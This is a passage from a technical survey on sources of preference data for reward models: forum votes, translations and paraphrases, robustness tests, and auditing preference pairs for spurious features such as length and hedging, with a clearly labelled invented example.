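| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer with search results | The same answer after a model corrupted its claims |
| Relevant sources | ChatGPT's answer based on relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer based on irrelevant passages |
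| Thoroughness | A model's combination of the two most popular answers | A less popular answer |

The relevance pairs use natural texts, though a researcher paired them. Rosset and colleagues favoured popular answers when choosing the off-topic ones, to stop a model from recognising them by their length or style. The other four kinds of pair are synthetic.

They then tested small models with about 220 million parameters on 500 difficult research questions. At least three people judged each pair of machine-written answers. The model trained on votes alone agreed with the majority only 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model trained on votes and all five principles agreed 66.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4, at 65.4%.

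A result well below 50% means that the votes taught the model something that runs against people's preferences. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs, but the vote-trained model agreed with their choices in only 28%. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to noisy votes, the lack of off-topic answers, and differences in style between human and machine writing. Style seems the most important here, because adding the relevance pairs lowered agreement to 34.2%, while adding the grounding pairs, the first to contain machine-written text, raised it to 56.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with machine text rather than from the principle itself.

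Larger models trained on votes do better. A 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on Stack Exchange votes alone agreed with 62.8% of visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). The questions and judges differed from those in Rosset and colleagues' test, but the 38.3% reported there clearly doesn't hold for every model trained on votes.

### Training on votes first

Training on votes can also prepare a model to learn from a smaller set of more careful judgements. Askell and colleagues introduced this as *preference model pre-training*. They trained an ordinary language model on 8.3 million pairs drawn from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia sections before and after someone reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned it on a smaller dataset, such as people's rankings of summaries. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped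 models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones.

It worked better when they first split each ranked pair into two comparisons. If answer A has more votes than answer B, the model learns to give

- "GOOD: A" a higher score than "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" a higher score than "GOOD: B"

The model now judges each text by itself and no longer has to place A and B on a common scale. Each question still supplies one good and one bad answer, so the topic alone can't predict the label. Training this way raised accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with training on the ranked pairs, by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and by 2 points with 5,000.

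Askell and colleagues think that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed ranking that it may have to unlearn when the next dataset ranks texts differently. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. They first trained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 pairs of symbols swapped, then fine-tuned the models on the original order. The first stage helped less as the number of swaps grew, and beyond some point it was worse than no first stage. A model first trained only on which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one first trained on a moderately scrambled order. Coarse labels are therefore a reasonable choice when it is unclear how closely the forum's ranking matches the later one. If the two are very similar, the full ranking should work better.

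The extra stage also needed a second objective, imitating the better text in each pair. Without this objective, training on votes helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but was worse than skipping the stage when there were more. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to compare texts picks up trivial features, such as length and the frequency of certain words.

### Fifteen million votes

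Wang and colleagues, many of them at Alibaba, asked whether a model keeps improving with more votes. They first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks and includes an existing reward model, ArmoRM, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
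|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Questions with known answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange is the best of the three forums on every test. Wang and colleagues attribute the quality of its data to stricter moderation. Their method ignores posting times, so the advantage early comments have in collecting votes may explain some of Reddit's poor results.

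Votes on mathematics were about as useful as votes on all topics, so the researchers conclude that preferences carry over between topics. Stanford, however, warns in its documentation that a model trained on the cooking subreddit will do badly on the car subreddit. But predicting car enthusiasts' votes requires knowing their tastes, while benchmark scores depend mostly on qualities such as correctness, which members of a mathematics forum also value.

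Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised the RMB score from 66.1% to 76.1% for Quora but barely changed it for Stack Exchange. Models trained only on the removed pairs scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, far worse than guessing. They argue that these pairs reflect real preferences, not noise, and that filtering mainly teaches a model to copy the reward model. But any model that learns to contradict a good reward model will do badly on tests where that reward model does well, so the low scores don't show whether the votes or the reward model were right about the removed pairs.

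They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The effect of more data depended on the test:

| Type of test | What happened to the loss as training data grew |
|---|---|
| Spotting answers with planted errors, or that are off topic or incomplete | It fell steadily at every model size |
| Choosing correct answers in mathematics, code, science and instruction-following | The smallest model did not improve; the middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others; the largest improved on all of them |
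| Matching subjective preferences, from Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | It soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

### Does style explain the split?

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that style came to influence the models less but still influenced some of the judges. The first part has good support. Early in training, a model correctly judged 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. The models' preference for longer answers weakened, although it remained stronger than the voters'. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model could still raise its score somewhat by padding its answers.

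To test the second part, the researchers adjusted the comparison for length and for the number of lists, headings and bold text. After this adjustment, the largest model did better than the middle one on the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors and trained annotators, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Differences in style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of a larger model.

But adjusting for length and formatting did not make further training help, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. The adjustment also made very little difference to the results for trained annotators, where the loss did not fall either, so length and formatting can't be the main explanation there. Tone, humour or cultural expectations, which the adjustment does not cover, could also matter.

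Another experiment supports a narrower version of the explanation, that a disagreement about length can make a reward model look worse as it learns, at least when the judge is another model. The reward models picked the best of 256 answers to each prompt in Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, and an AI judge rated their choices. As training went on, they picked shorter answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concision, the largest model kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is simply asked for the best answer from a human perspective, it peaked at 0.6 million.

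### What the votes add after fine-tuning

Votes might give a model a better starting point even where they did not help on their own. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on three datasets, with and without first training it on votes. The table shows the model's style-adjusted accuracy in per cent, first without the votes and then with them.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
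|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Spotting flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The votes help most when the other preference dataset is small, and add little when it has 800,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues report relative gains, so their 14% gain on code with HelpSteer2 is the 8.5-point rise in the table. The gains on the subjective test are small but consistent, which suggests that the model learned something useful about subjective preferences from the votes. Harmlessness does not improve consistently.

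They also trained a language model against reward models made with and without the votes. On their own tests, starting from the votes raised the language model's score from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for code. Its scores on two of three public tests barely changed.

Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check much mathematics and code automatically, and need reward models mainly for subjective questions. But more votes helped least on those questions. Not everyone includes the extra stage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model that starts directly from a general chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

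A reward model that predicts votes well is not necessarily good for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from *LitBench*, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its judgments to train smaller judges, then used those to train language models to write stories. Smaller judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the large judge more often on existing stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with judges that answered immediately led to better story-writing models, as measured by the large judge.

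The two kinds of small judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues stress that the large judge learned from votes on stories written by people, and that its agreement with those votes does not show that it can judge the new, machine-written stories. Checking whether it can would require asking readers to judge those stories too.

### Whose approval a vote records

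If one answer has more votes than another, the people who saw the answers and chose to vote approved of it more, on balance. This is useful evidence of a community's taste, but it does not show why the voters approved, and a better-or-worse label also omits how many disagreed.

Suppose 60% of a forum's voters like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, and 100 people vote on each question for the kind they like. The brief answer will win in about 98% of the pairs that aren't tied. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those pairs will score brief answers about 4.1 higher than detailed ones, although a difference of 0.4 would match the voters' 60–40 split. More voters make this worse, because the majority then wins even more often. Using the vote counts, as *VPO* does, can preserve some of the disagreement, but it can't recover the views of people who left the forum because they disliked its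 answers.

Votes are also a poor measure of harm to people who don't vote. A landlord might ask how to keep a tenant's deposit and get an effective but unfair suggestion, which other landlords upvote. The tenant will probably never see the suggestion. Stanford advises against using SHP to reduce harm, partly because the dataset was not designed to include the toxic text a model would need to learn from.

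The safety results in *WorldPM* are also mixed. With more training on votes, the models remained good at handling harmful requests but became worse at handling harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On a broader test of harmlessness, the smallest model improved while the largest got worse.

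## Choosing a source: translations and paraphrases

Someone who translates or paraphrases a text usually tries to keep its meaning, so these pairs mainly show a learner which differences to ignore. Researchers use them to find directions for language or style, to train models to score both texts alike, and to test whether a value judgement stays the same when the wording or language changes. These uses all assume that the two texts mean the same thing, but their meanings often differ slightly. Translators' corrections of a machine's draft are a different kind of pair, because their order shows which text is better.

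### Translating "you"

In the film The Grand Budapest Hotel, someone asks "What are you doing here?" Levshina's *A Multivariate Study of T/V Forms in European Languages* quotes the Polish subtitle, "Co tu robisz?" The verb has the informal ending, which suits a friend or a child. The polite version would be "Co pan tu robi?" to a man and "Co pani tu robi?" to a woman. The English sentence is neither formal nor informal, so a Polish translator has to add a level of politeness. The polite version also adds the listener's gender, and translating it back into English removes both additions.

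Levshina looked at how subtitles in other languages handle 243 uses of "you" or "yourself" from nine films, all addressed to one person.

| Subtitles | Informal | Formal | Other or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 71 | 152 | 20 |
| German | 91 | 133 | 19 |
| Russian | 112 | 120 | 11 |
| Polish | 150 | 70 | 23 |
| Swedish | 159 | 66 | 18 |

If formal counts as 1, informal as −1 and everything else as 0, the average shift from English is +0.33 for French and −0.38 for Swedish. A direction for French learned from the average difference in these subtitles would therefore include some formality, and a direction for Swedish would include some informality.

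The choice also depends on what the translator knows. In the first episode of *House*, the Slovak translator had the doctor and his boss speak informally, because later episodes reveal that they went to the same university and had an affair. The Czech translator, apparently unaware of this, used the formal pronoun. Bączkowska compared Polish subtitles by amateurs and by students of English, and found that the amateurs' were less polite. Ushie and Nishio (2009) point out in *Politeness in English Subtitles of Japanese Movies* that translators may drop whatever only expresses politeness, because subtitles must be short.

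Counting pronouns is a poor way to find these shifts, because over 90% of the cases in the Spanish translations covered by *A contrastive study of the second-person pronouns tú/usted* (2026) rely on the verb's ending.

### Translating "must"

Translators of laws are presumably more careful than amateur subtitlers, but they too sometimes change the force of an obligation. Jelovšek (2021), in *Translating Strong Obligation in Slovene and English Legal Texts*, compared ten Slovene laws with their English translations. The Slovene verb for "must" expresses a strong obligation 770 times, and the translators weakened it to "should" five times. In one case, the Slovene text requires a tenant whose lease is running out to vacate the apartment, but in English "he should vacate" it, which sounds like advice. In ten EU acts, Jelovšek found more shifts the other way, from "should" in English to "must"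 in Slovene. Of the 83 strong obligations that use this verb in the Slovene versions, 15 correspond to "should" in English, although 12 of those come from a single act.

Under the Slovene text of another law, a patient can complain about staff within 15 days of the incident, while under the English text the patient must complain within 30 days of the end of treatment. Jelovšek considers the change of verb harmless because the deadline binds the patient either way. But the deadlines also differ, perhaps because the texts come from different versions of the law.

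Slovene laws can also impose an obligation by stating it as a fact. One says that a patient's refusal of surgery "is noted" on a form, which the translator rendered as "must be noted". A lawyer would read the same duty in both, but a language model might not. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences about everyday situations express an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the sentences without a word such as "must" or "should", and for 98% of those with one. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding such a word raised people's ratings from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

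The choice of word mattered less. On average, the models treated 86% of the everyday sentences as obligations with "must" and 79% with "should". So a model might barely respond to the weaker wording about the tenant but fail to recognize the duty to fill in the form, even though the tenant's case would probably worry a human reader more. This is a guess, because Park and colleagues tested only English.

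Linguists call departures of this kind translation shifts. Cyrus, in *Building a resource for studying translation shifts*, describes marking them by hand in English parliamentary proceedings and their German translations. WikiMatrix is a collection of 135 million sentence pairs selected automatically by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors meant to capture meaning in any language). *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (2020) finds that this method misses many differences in meaning. Better alignment would not remove them all, because even a correct translation may not be equivalent to its source, as *Identifying Semantic Divergences in Parallel Text without Annotations* (2018) argues.

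### Directions for language and style

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computes a direction for a language by averaging the activation differences between sets of questions and answers in two languages. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) does the same with 997 sentences from FLORES, a translation benchmark. Professional translators produced FLORES for research, so its pairs are not naturally occurring.

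The average difference between paired sentences equals the difference between the English and French averages, so shuffling the French sentences would give exactly the same direction. The pairing helps only by ensuring that both sides cover the same content. Two large collections of unpaired text on similar topics might do nearly as well, and *LangFIR* (2026) looks for language-specific features in monolingual text alone.

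If English is always the original, every French sentence is a translation, so being in French can't be separated from being a translation. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) describes how translated text can carry both traces of the source language and habits that come from translating as such. With equal numbers of sentences translated in each direction, the average difference in "being a translation" between the English and French sides would be zero.

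Translations can also supply pairs that differ in style. When two people subtitle the same film in Polish, one may write "Co tu robisz?" and the other "Co pan tu robi?", a natural pair that differs almost only in formality and the listener's gender. Some tests of direction-finding use pairs of single words, which avoid most translation shifts but are less like ordinary text.

### Scores that depend on the language

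Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every answer in Ukrainian. If both answers in each training pair are in the same language, the extra points cancel, so the Bradley-Terry loss never corrects them. Testing the model on pairs of Ukrainian answers will not reveal them either.

Real reward models have this problem. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted language models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French, Italian and Spanish the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages that make up less of the web (a rank correlation of −0.81 between web share and score).

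One reward model based on Llama picked the better answer in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with a single cut-off score for all languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it in both languages. The answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

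Only some uses require scores that are comparable across languages. *CroCo* (2026) does not, because it only ranks answers within a language. It also reports that a newer reward model gives similar average scores in different languages, but language models wrote those answers separately in each language, so they were not translations of each other. The averages could look similar even if the answers were worse in some languages, provided the reward model scored those languages more generously.

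Training on translations could correct the extra points, because a text and its translation should get the same score. However, a reward model should not ignore language completely. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps each prompt in its original language, translates the answer into ten languages, and treats similar scores as a sign of consistency. But someone who asks a question in Thai and gets the answer in Spanish has good reason to rate it lower.

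### How far rewording lowers accuracy

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of reward models on paraphrases. It alters the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations use templates, such as adding quotation marks. Some imitate everyday noise, including typos and speech recognition errors, and others target code, mathematics or safety. In the paper's example of a paraphrase, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the answer "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin".

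The table shows how often one of the ten models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, still preferred the better answer.

| Alteration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word each from the prompt and the answer | 91% | 89% |
| Deleting a letter from 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing with Llama 3 70B | 91% | 75% |
| Translating into Spanish and back, five times | 90% | 75% |
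| Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swapping the answer format of right and wrong mathematical solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Adding "# bad" to each line of correct code and "# good" to each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

Paraphrasing lowered the models' scores by about 8 to 16 points, and back-translation by 5 to 15. Oddly, fluent paraphrases lowered scores more than missing letters did. The models may depend heavily on particular wording. But Llama wrote the paraphrases, and it may have fixed clumsy writing that had helped make the worse answer worse. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so the paraphrase results probably overstate the models' faults somewhat.

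The mathematical result is clearer. In RewardBench, the final answer appears in a box in every correct solution and under a heading in every wrong one, and the model evidently relied on this spurious difference in format.

### What training for consistency recovers

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by making the following loss small on average:

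(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, s is the score in the training data, y′ is Llama's paraphrase of the answer, and α is a constant, usually 10. The first term pulls the model's score towards s, and the second pulls the scores of y and y′ together. The table gives accuracy before and after the alterations, averaged over all of them.

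| Type of pair | Standard training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

For both kinds of chat, consistency training roughly halves the drop in accuracy when text is altered. But a drop can also shrink because accuracy on the original text is lower. For difficult chat, this accounts for 4.2 points of the reduction, and higher accuracy on altered text accounts for 3.6. On safety, the model trained for consistency is less accurate on both original and altered text. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data contain no explicit safety examples, though the data contain no explicit code or mathematics either.

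Although the training used paraphrases, it often helped more with other alterations. On difficult chat, the drop from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average drop from the other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same scores also helped, but less. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to choose answers or to select training data for a language model, an AI judge preferred the consistent model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other training methods.

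### When a moral verdict changes

If a model condemns an act in one language and excuses it in another, the model may be at fault, or the translation may have changed the description of the act. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages, mostly on machine translations of existing moral questions. On questions originally written in English, the verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish 18% of the time, from those in Russian 20% of the time, and from those in Chinese 21% of the time.

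In one example, the model judged a speaker's excuse for no longer exercising with a trainer, which was that the trainer was taking a break after overworking. The model accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing would be pointless. That explanation supports stopping and so contradicts the verdict, which suggests a fault in the model. But the translation might also have made it unclear which decision the model was judging, so someone would need to check the Arabic question.

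Farid and colleagues had native speakers compare several translation systems on a sample, and used the one that best kept the meaning. They also found that translations of the same question had similar embeddings, but this is weaker evidence because a similar method missed many differences in WikiMatrix. Their best control is a set of 194 questions per language that needed no translation, with answers from people who speak the language. Agreement with those people, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain that gap, though harder questions or less agreement among the Hindi speakers might explain some of it. On this set, verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed only 9% to 13% of the time. The rates were higher on the other sets, perhaps partly because the questions were different, but translation may also have caused some of the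 disagreement there.

Back-translation can help find such causes. *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing* (2020) translates a message into another language and back, then compares the politeness of the two versions. Both are in the same language, so nobody has to compare politeness across languages. But back-translation detects only what was lost in translation. "What are you doing here?" can become "Co tu robisz?" and return as the same English sentence, without the informality that the Polish added. Finding additions requires starting from the Polish or asking someone who reads both languages. It also helps to ask speakers of each language for their verdicts. If their verdicts change along with the model's, the difference is probably real.

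The same question arises for paraphrases within a language. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each conflict in several ways, and four other models judged the results. Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is weak evidence that the edits mattered, because the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of the conflicts when they judged the original text again. Any such test needs to measure how often verdicts change when the text stays the same.

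Rewriting the conflict from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten texts and found that all kept the central conflict. But a reader may reasonably trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending their own behaviour, so some of the changed verdicts may be sensible. The instructions to the models also varied with the format, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instructions alone can change many verdicts.

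### What a model may learn to ignore

Translations and paraphrases are unordered pairs, so when the two texts get different scores, the pair can't show which score is right. The scores of −4.51 and +3.57 show only that at least one of them is wrong. Anyone training a model to be consistent therefore has to decide what it should be consistent with. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) tries several options, including pulling the answers in every language towards the English ones, or towards the combined answers from all languages. In arithmetic, the result can be checked against a correct answer, but on moral questions the first option would make the model's English judgements the standard.

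Consistency training can also remove distinctions that matter. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) notes that replacing "should" with "need to" can keep the sense of necessity but change the writer's attitude to the reader, since "should" often gives moral advice while "need to" often presents a practical task. Many people would call two sentences that differ only in this way paraphrases, and training a model to score them alike teaches it to ignore the difference in tone.

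To see how strong this effect can be, suppose people's scores rise by 1 for each unit of friendliness, which has a standard deviation of 1 across answers and is unrelated to anything else they value. If every paraphrase makes the text half a unit friendlier or less friendly, the loss used by Wu and colleagues, with α at 10, is smallest when the weight on friendliness is 1/(1 + 10 · 0.5²), or about 0.29, instead of the correct 1. If the paraphrases shift friendliness by only a tenth of a unit, the weight is 0.91. These weights are the same even if the shifts average to zero, because the loss squares each shift.

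The risk is smaller when the model isn't judging the wording itself. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that judge a robot's progress on a task from a written instruction. Penalizing these models for giving different scores when the instruction was paraphrased made them more consistent and more accurate, because rewording an instruction does not change what the robot did. In a chatbot's answer, however, the wording is part of what is being judged. A doctor's "you should stop drinking" and "stop drinking" give the same advice, but a patient may well prefer one of them.

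## Auditing the pairs before training

An audit checks whether the preferred texts differ from the others mainly in the concept the pairs are meant to teach. It consists mostly of counting and doesn't require a trained reward model.

1. Write down which concept the pairs should show, precisely enough that two people would agree on which text has more of it.
2. Measure that concept and its likely rivals in both texts: length, formatting, tone, topic, authorship and date.
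3. Count how often each feature is higher, the same or lower in the preferred text.
4. Work out how often each feature alone would pick the preferred text.
5. Count the pairs in which the target concept and each rival move in opposite directions.
6. Decide whether to filter the pairs, stratify them, reweight them or collect more.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot drafts that users corrected, and wants to train a reward model for accuracy. All the numbers in this example are invented.

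The company defines the more accurate text as the one with fewer false statements. Fact-checkers count the false statements without knowing which text is the correction, since they might otherwise expect it to be better. A program counts words, list items and hedges such as "about" and "probably", and ignores length differences under 5%.

| Feature | Higher in the corrected text | Same | Lower | How often it picks the corrected text |
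|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 620 | 330 | 50 | 78.5% |
| Length | 640 | 160 | 200 | 72% |
| Hedging | 380 | 540 | 80 | 65% |
| List items | 90 | 850 | 60 | 51.5% |
| Human editing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Date | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows how often you would be right if you always chose the text with more of the feature and tossed a coin for ties. For length, that is 640 correct choices plus half of the 160 ties, or 720 out of 1,000. The table omits topic because no correction changed it.

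Length predicts the order of each pair almost as well as accuracy does, while human editing and the date predict it perfectly. The company can remove the date by deleting timestamps. Human editing is harder to remove because a person worked on every corrected text and on none of the drafts, as in the LAMP collection.

The next table splits the pairs by accuracy. Each pair appears twice, once under its change in length and once under its change in hedging.

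| Corrected text is | Longer | Same length | Shorter | More hedged | Equally hedged | Less hedged | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 480 | 80 | 60 | 340 | 275 | 5 | 620 |
| Equally accurate | 140 | 70 | 120 | 33 | 227 | 70 | 330 |
| Less accurate | 20 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 38 | 5 | 50 |

The more accurate text is the shorter one in 80 pairs (60 + 20), but it contains less hedging in only 12 (5 + 7).

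The middle row suggests what users want when accuracy is not at stake. Users lengthened 140 of the drafts in that row and shortened 120, so they don't seem to care much about length. They removed hedges from 70 drafts and added them to 33. Yet across all 1,000 pairs, corrections add hedges almost five times as often as they remove them. These users apparently dislike hedging, but true statements often need more qualification than false ones. A reward model that detected hedges more easily than errors would learn to favor hedging, even though users seem to want less of it.

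### Choosing a remedy

The company decides to train on the 620 pairs in which accuracy rises. If it *filters* out every pair whose length changes, it is left with 80. It could instead *stratify* the pairs, sorting them by change in length and balancing the groups. It would keep all 60 pairs in which the text gets shorter, a random 60 of the 480 in which it gets longer, and the 80 in which its length stays the same. Length would then rise as often as it falls across the remaining 200 pairs.

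*Reweighting* keeps all 620 pairs but counts each of the 60 shorter ones eight times. This gives about as much precision as 246 equally weighted pairs, so it uses the data a little better than stratifying does. But a mistake in one of those 60 pairs also counts eight times.

Balancing hedging in the same way would mean counting each of five pairs 68 times, and five pairs are too few to weight so heavily. The company needs to collect more, perhaps by searching its logs for corrections that replace a vague error with a definite fact, such as "around 1900" with "in 1889". Weighting can't balance human editing, because no pair has a human-edited text on the worse side. Adding corrections of drafts that people wrote would help, since a person would have worked on both texts. After any change, the company should count the features again, because balancing one can unbalance another.

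Checking only whether longer answers win can miss a larger problem. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on the mathematics site of Stack Exchange. The earlier answer won 67.3% of the time, while the longer one won only 52.9% of the time.

The number of opposing pairs also affects how much a good test score means. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), AI judges compared answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers dropped pairs until the more informative answer was the wrong choice in half of those left, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

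### CreativePreferences

The Stack Exchange pairs come from CreativePreferences, which Spangher and colleagues assembled from 317 million naturally occurring judgements on 2.8 million texts. It covers seven fields, from mathematics and law to fiction and humour, and has 42 tasks, such as predicting whether maintainers will merge a piece of code or whether a story will get many upvotes. Many tasks label single texts as successful or not instead of pairing them, but features get confounded in the same way.

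To measure how much of people's taste can be put into words, the researchers compared a model that sees only a text's scores on written criteria with a full model that also reads the text. If the full model relied on spurious features, taste would look harder to describe than it is.

They measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random successful text above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

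One of the worst confounds came from their own data collection. For the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short stories, they first downloaded the winners from live websites and the longlisted stories from a web archive. Traces of the two download sources alone predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. After they downloaded every story from the archive, the AUC of a simple word-frequency classifier fell from 0.799 to 0.541.

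### Signals from outside, and features that travel together

*Channel tests* check for features that reflect only the text's surface or something outside the text. In one test, researchers scramble the words and score the text again. A criterion such as "the argument builds well" should then no longer predict success. If it still does, it is probably measuring vocabulary or length instead. In another test, researchers train a classifier to predict success from short strings of characters, then check whether it relies on strings unrelated to quality, such as bot notices.

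*Path tests* check whether a feature predicts success only because it is correlated with other features. For example, if horror prompts attract more first-person stories and more upvotes, first-person narration will look popular even if readers don't care about it. The researchers compare texts within groups that share the suspected cause, here genre, and see whether the feature still predicts success. Finally, a language model classifies each feature as concerning either the quality of the work or how the text was selected, collected or presented, and a second model settles disagreements.

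To test the audit, Spangher and colleagues planted false signals in a set of jokes. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, then wrote two criteria that detected it, one of them disguised as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". Both criteria had an AUC of about 0.70 overall and 0.50 when marked and unmarked jokes were analyzed separately. The audit caught both, though scrambling the words did not expose them. It also caught a sample in which the researchers had made popular jokes more recent, and it flagged none of 112 genuine criteria.

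This is good evidence that the tests catch strong, simple artefacts. But the statistical tests flagged only six of the 68 other joke features that the researchers treat as spurious. Identifying the other 62 depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as quality. The full design has 14 checks, but the team ran only six of them on every task.

### What happened when they removed spurious features

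The team used three remedies. If a spurious feature was present in more than 60% of the texts, they stratified, comparing texts only with others at the same level of the feature. If it was easy to cut out, such as a web address or a signature, they stripped it from every text. Otherwise they *residualised*, which means predicting the model's score from the spurious features and subtracting the prediction:

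corrected score = model's score − score predicted from the spurious features

If the full model gives a story 0.7, and stories with similar line breaks and punctuation typically get 0.6, the corrected score is 0.1. This difference is the part of the score that those features can't predict, at least with a linear formula.

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the researchers first balanced length, because popular stories had been 30% longer on average. After balancing, the full model had an AUC of 0.792. Removing 70 spurious features by residualising lowered it by 0.055, to 0.737. Removing 70 shuffled, meaningless features the same way lowered it by only 0.008, so most of the 0.055 drop came from losing the information in the spurious features.

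Written criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, and the researchers estimate that finding more criteria by the same methods would raise this to only about 0.668. When they added criteria found by other published methods, however, the AUC rose to 0.703, with an estimated ceiling of 0.712. The gap that remains after removing spurious features is then only 0.025. Another test suggests a larger gap, since adding the full model's score to both the written criteria and the spurious features raised the AUC by 0.099. The full model has evidently learned something that neither contains.

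It is hard to say what the full model captures beyond the written criteria. In rankings of machine-written stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Two people also read texts from several tasks that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, which are easy to notice but hard to define.

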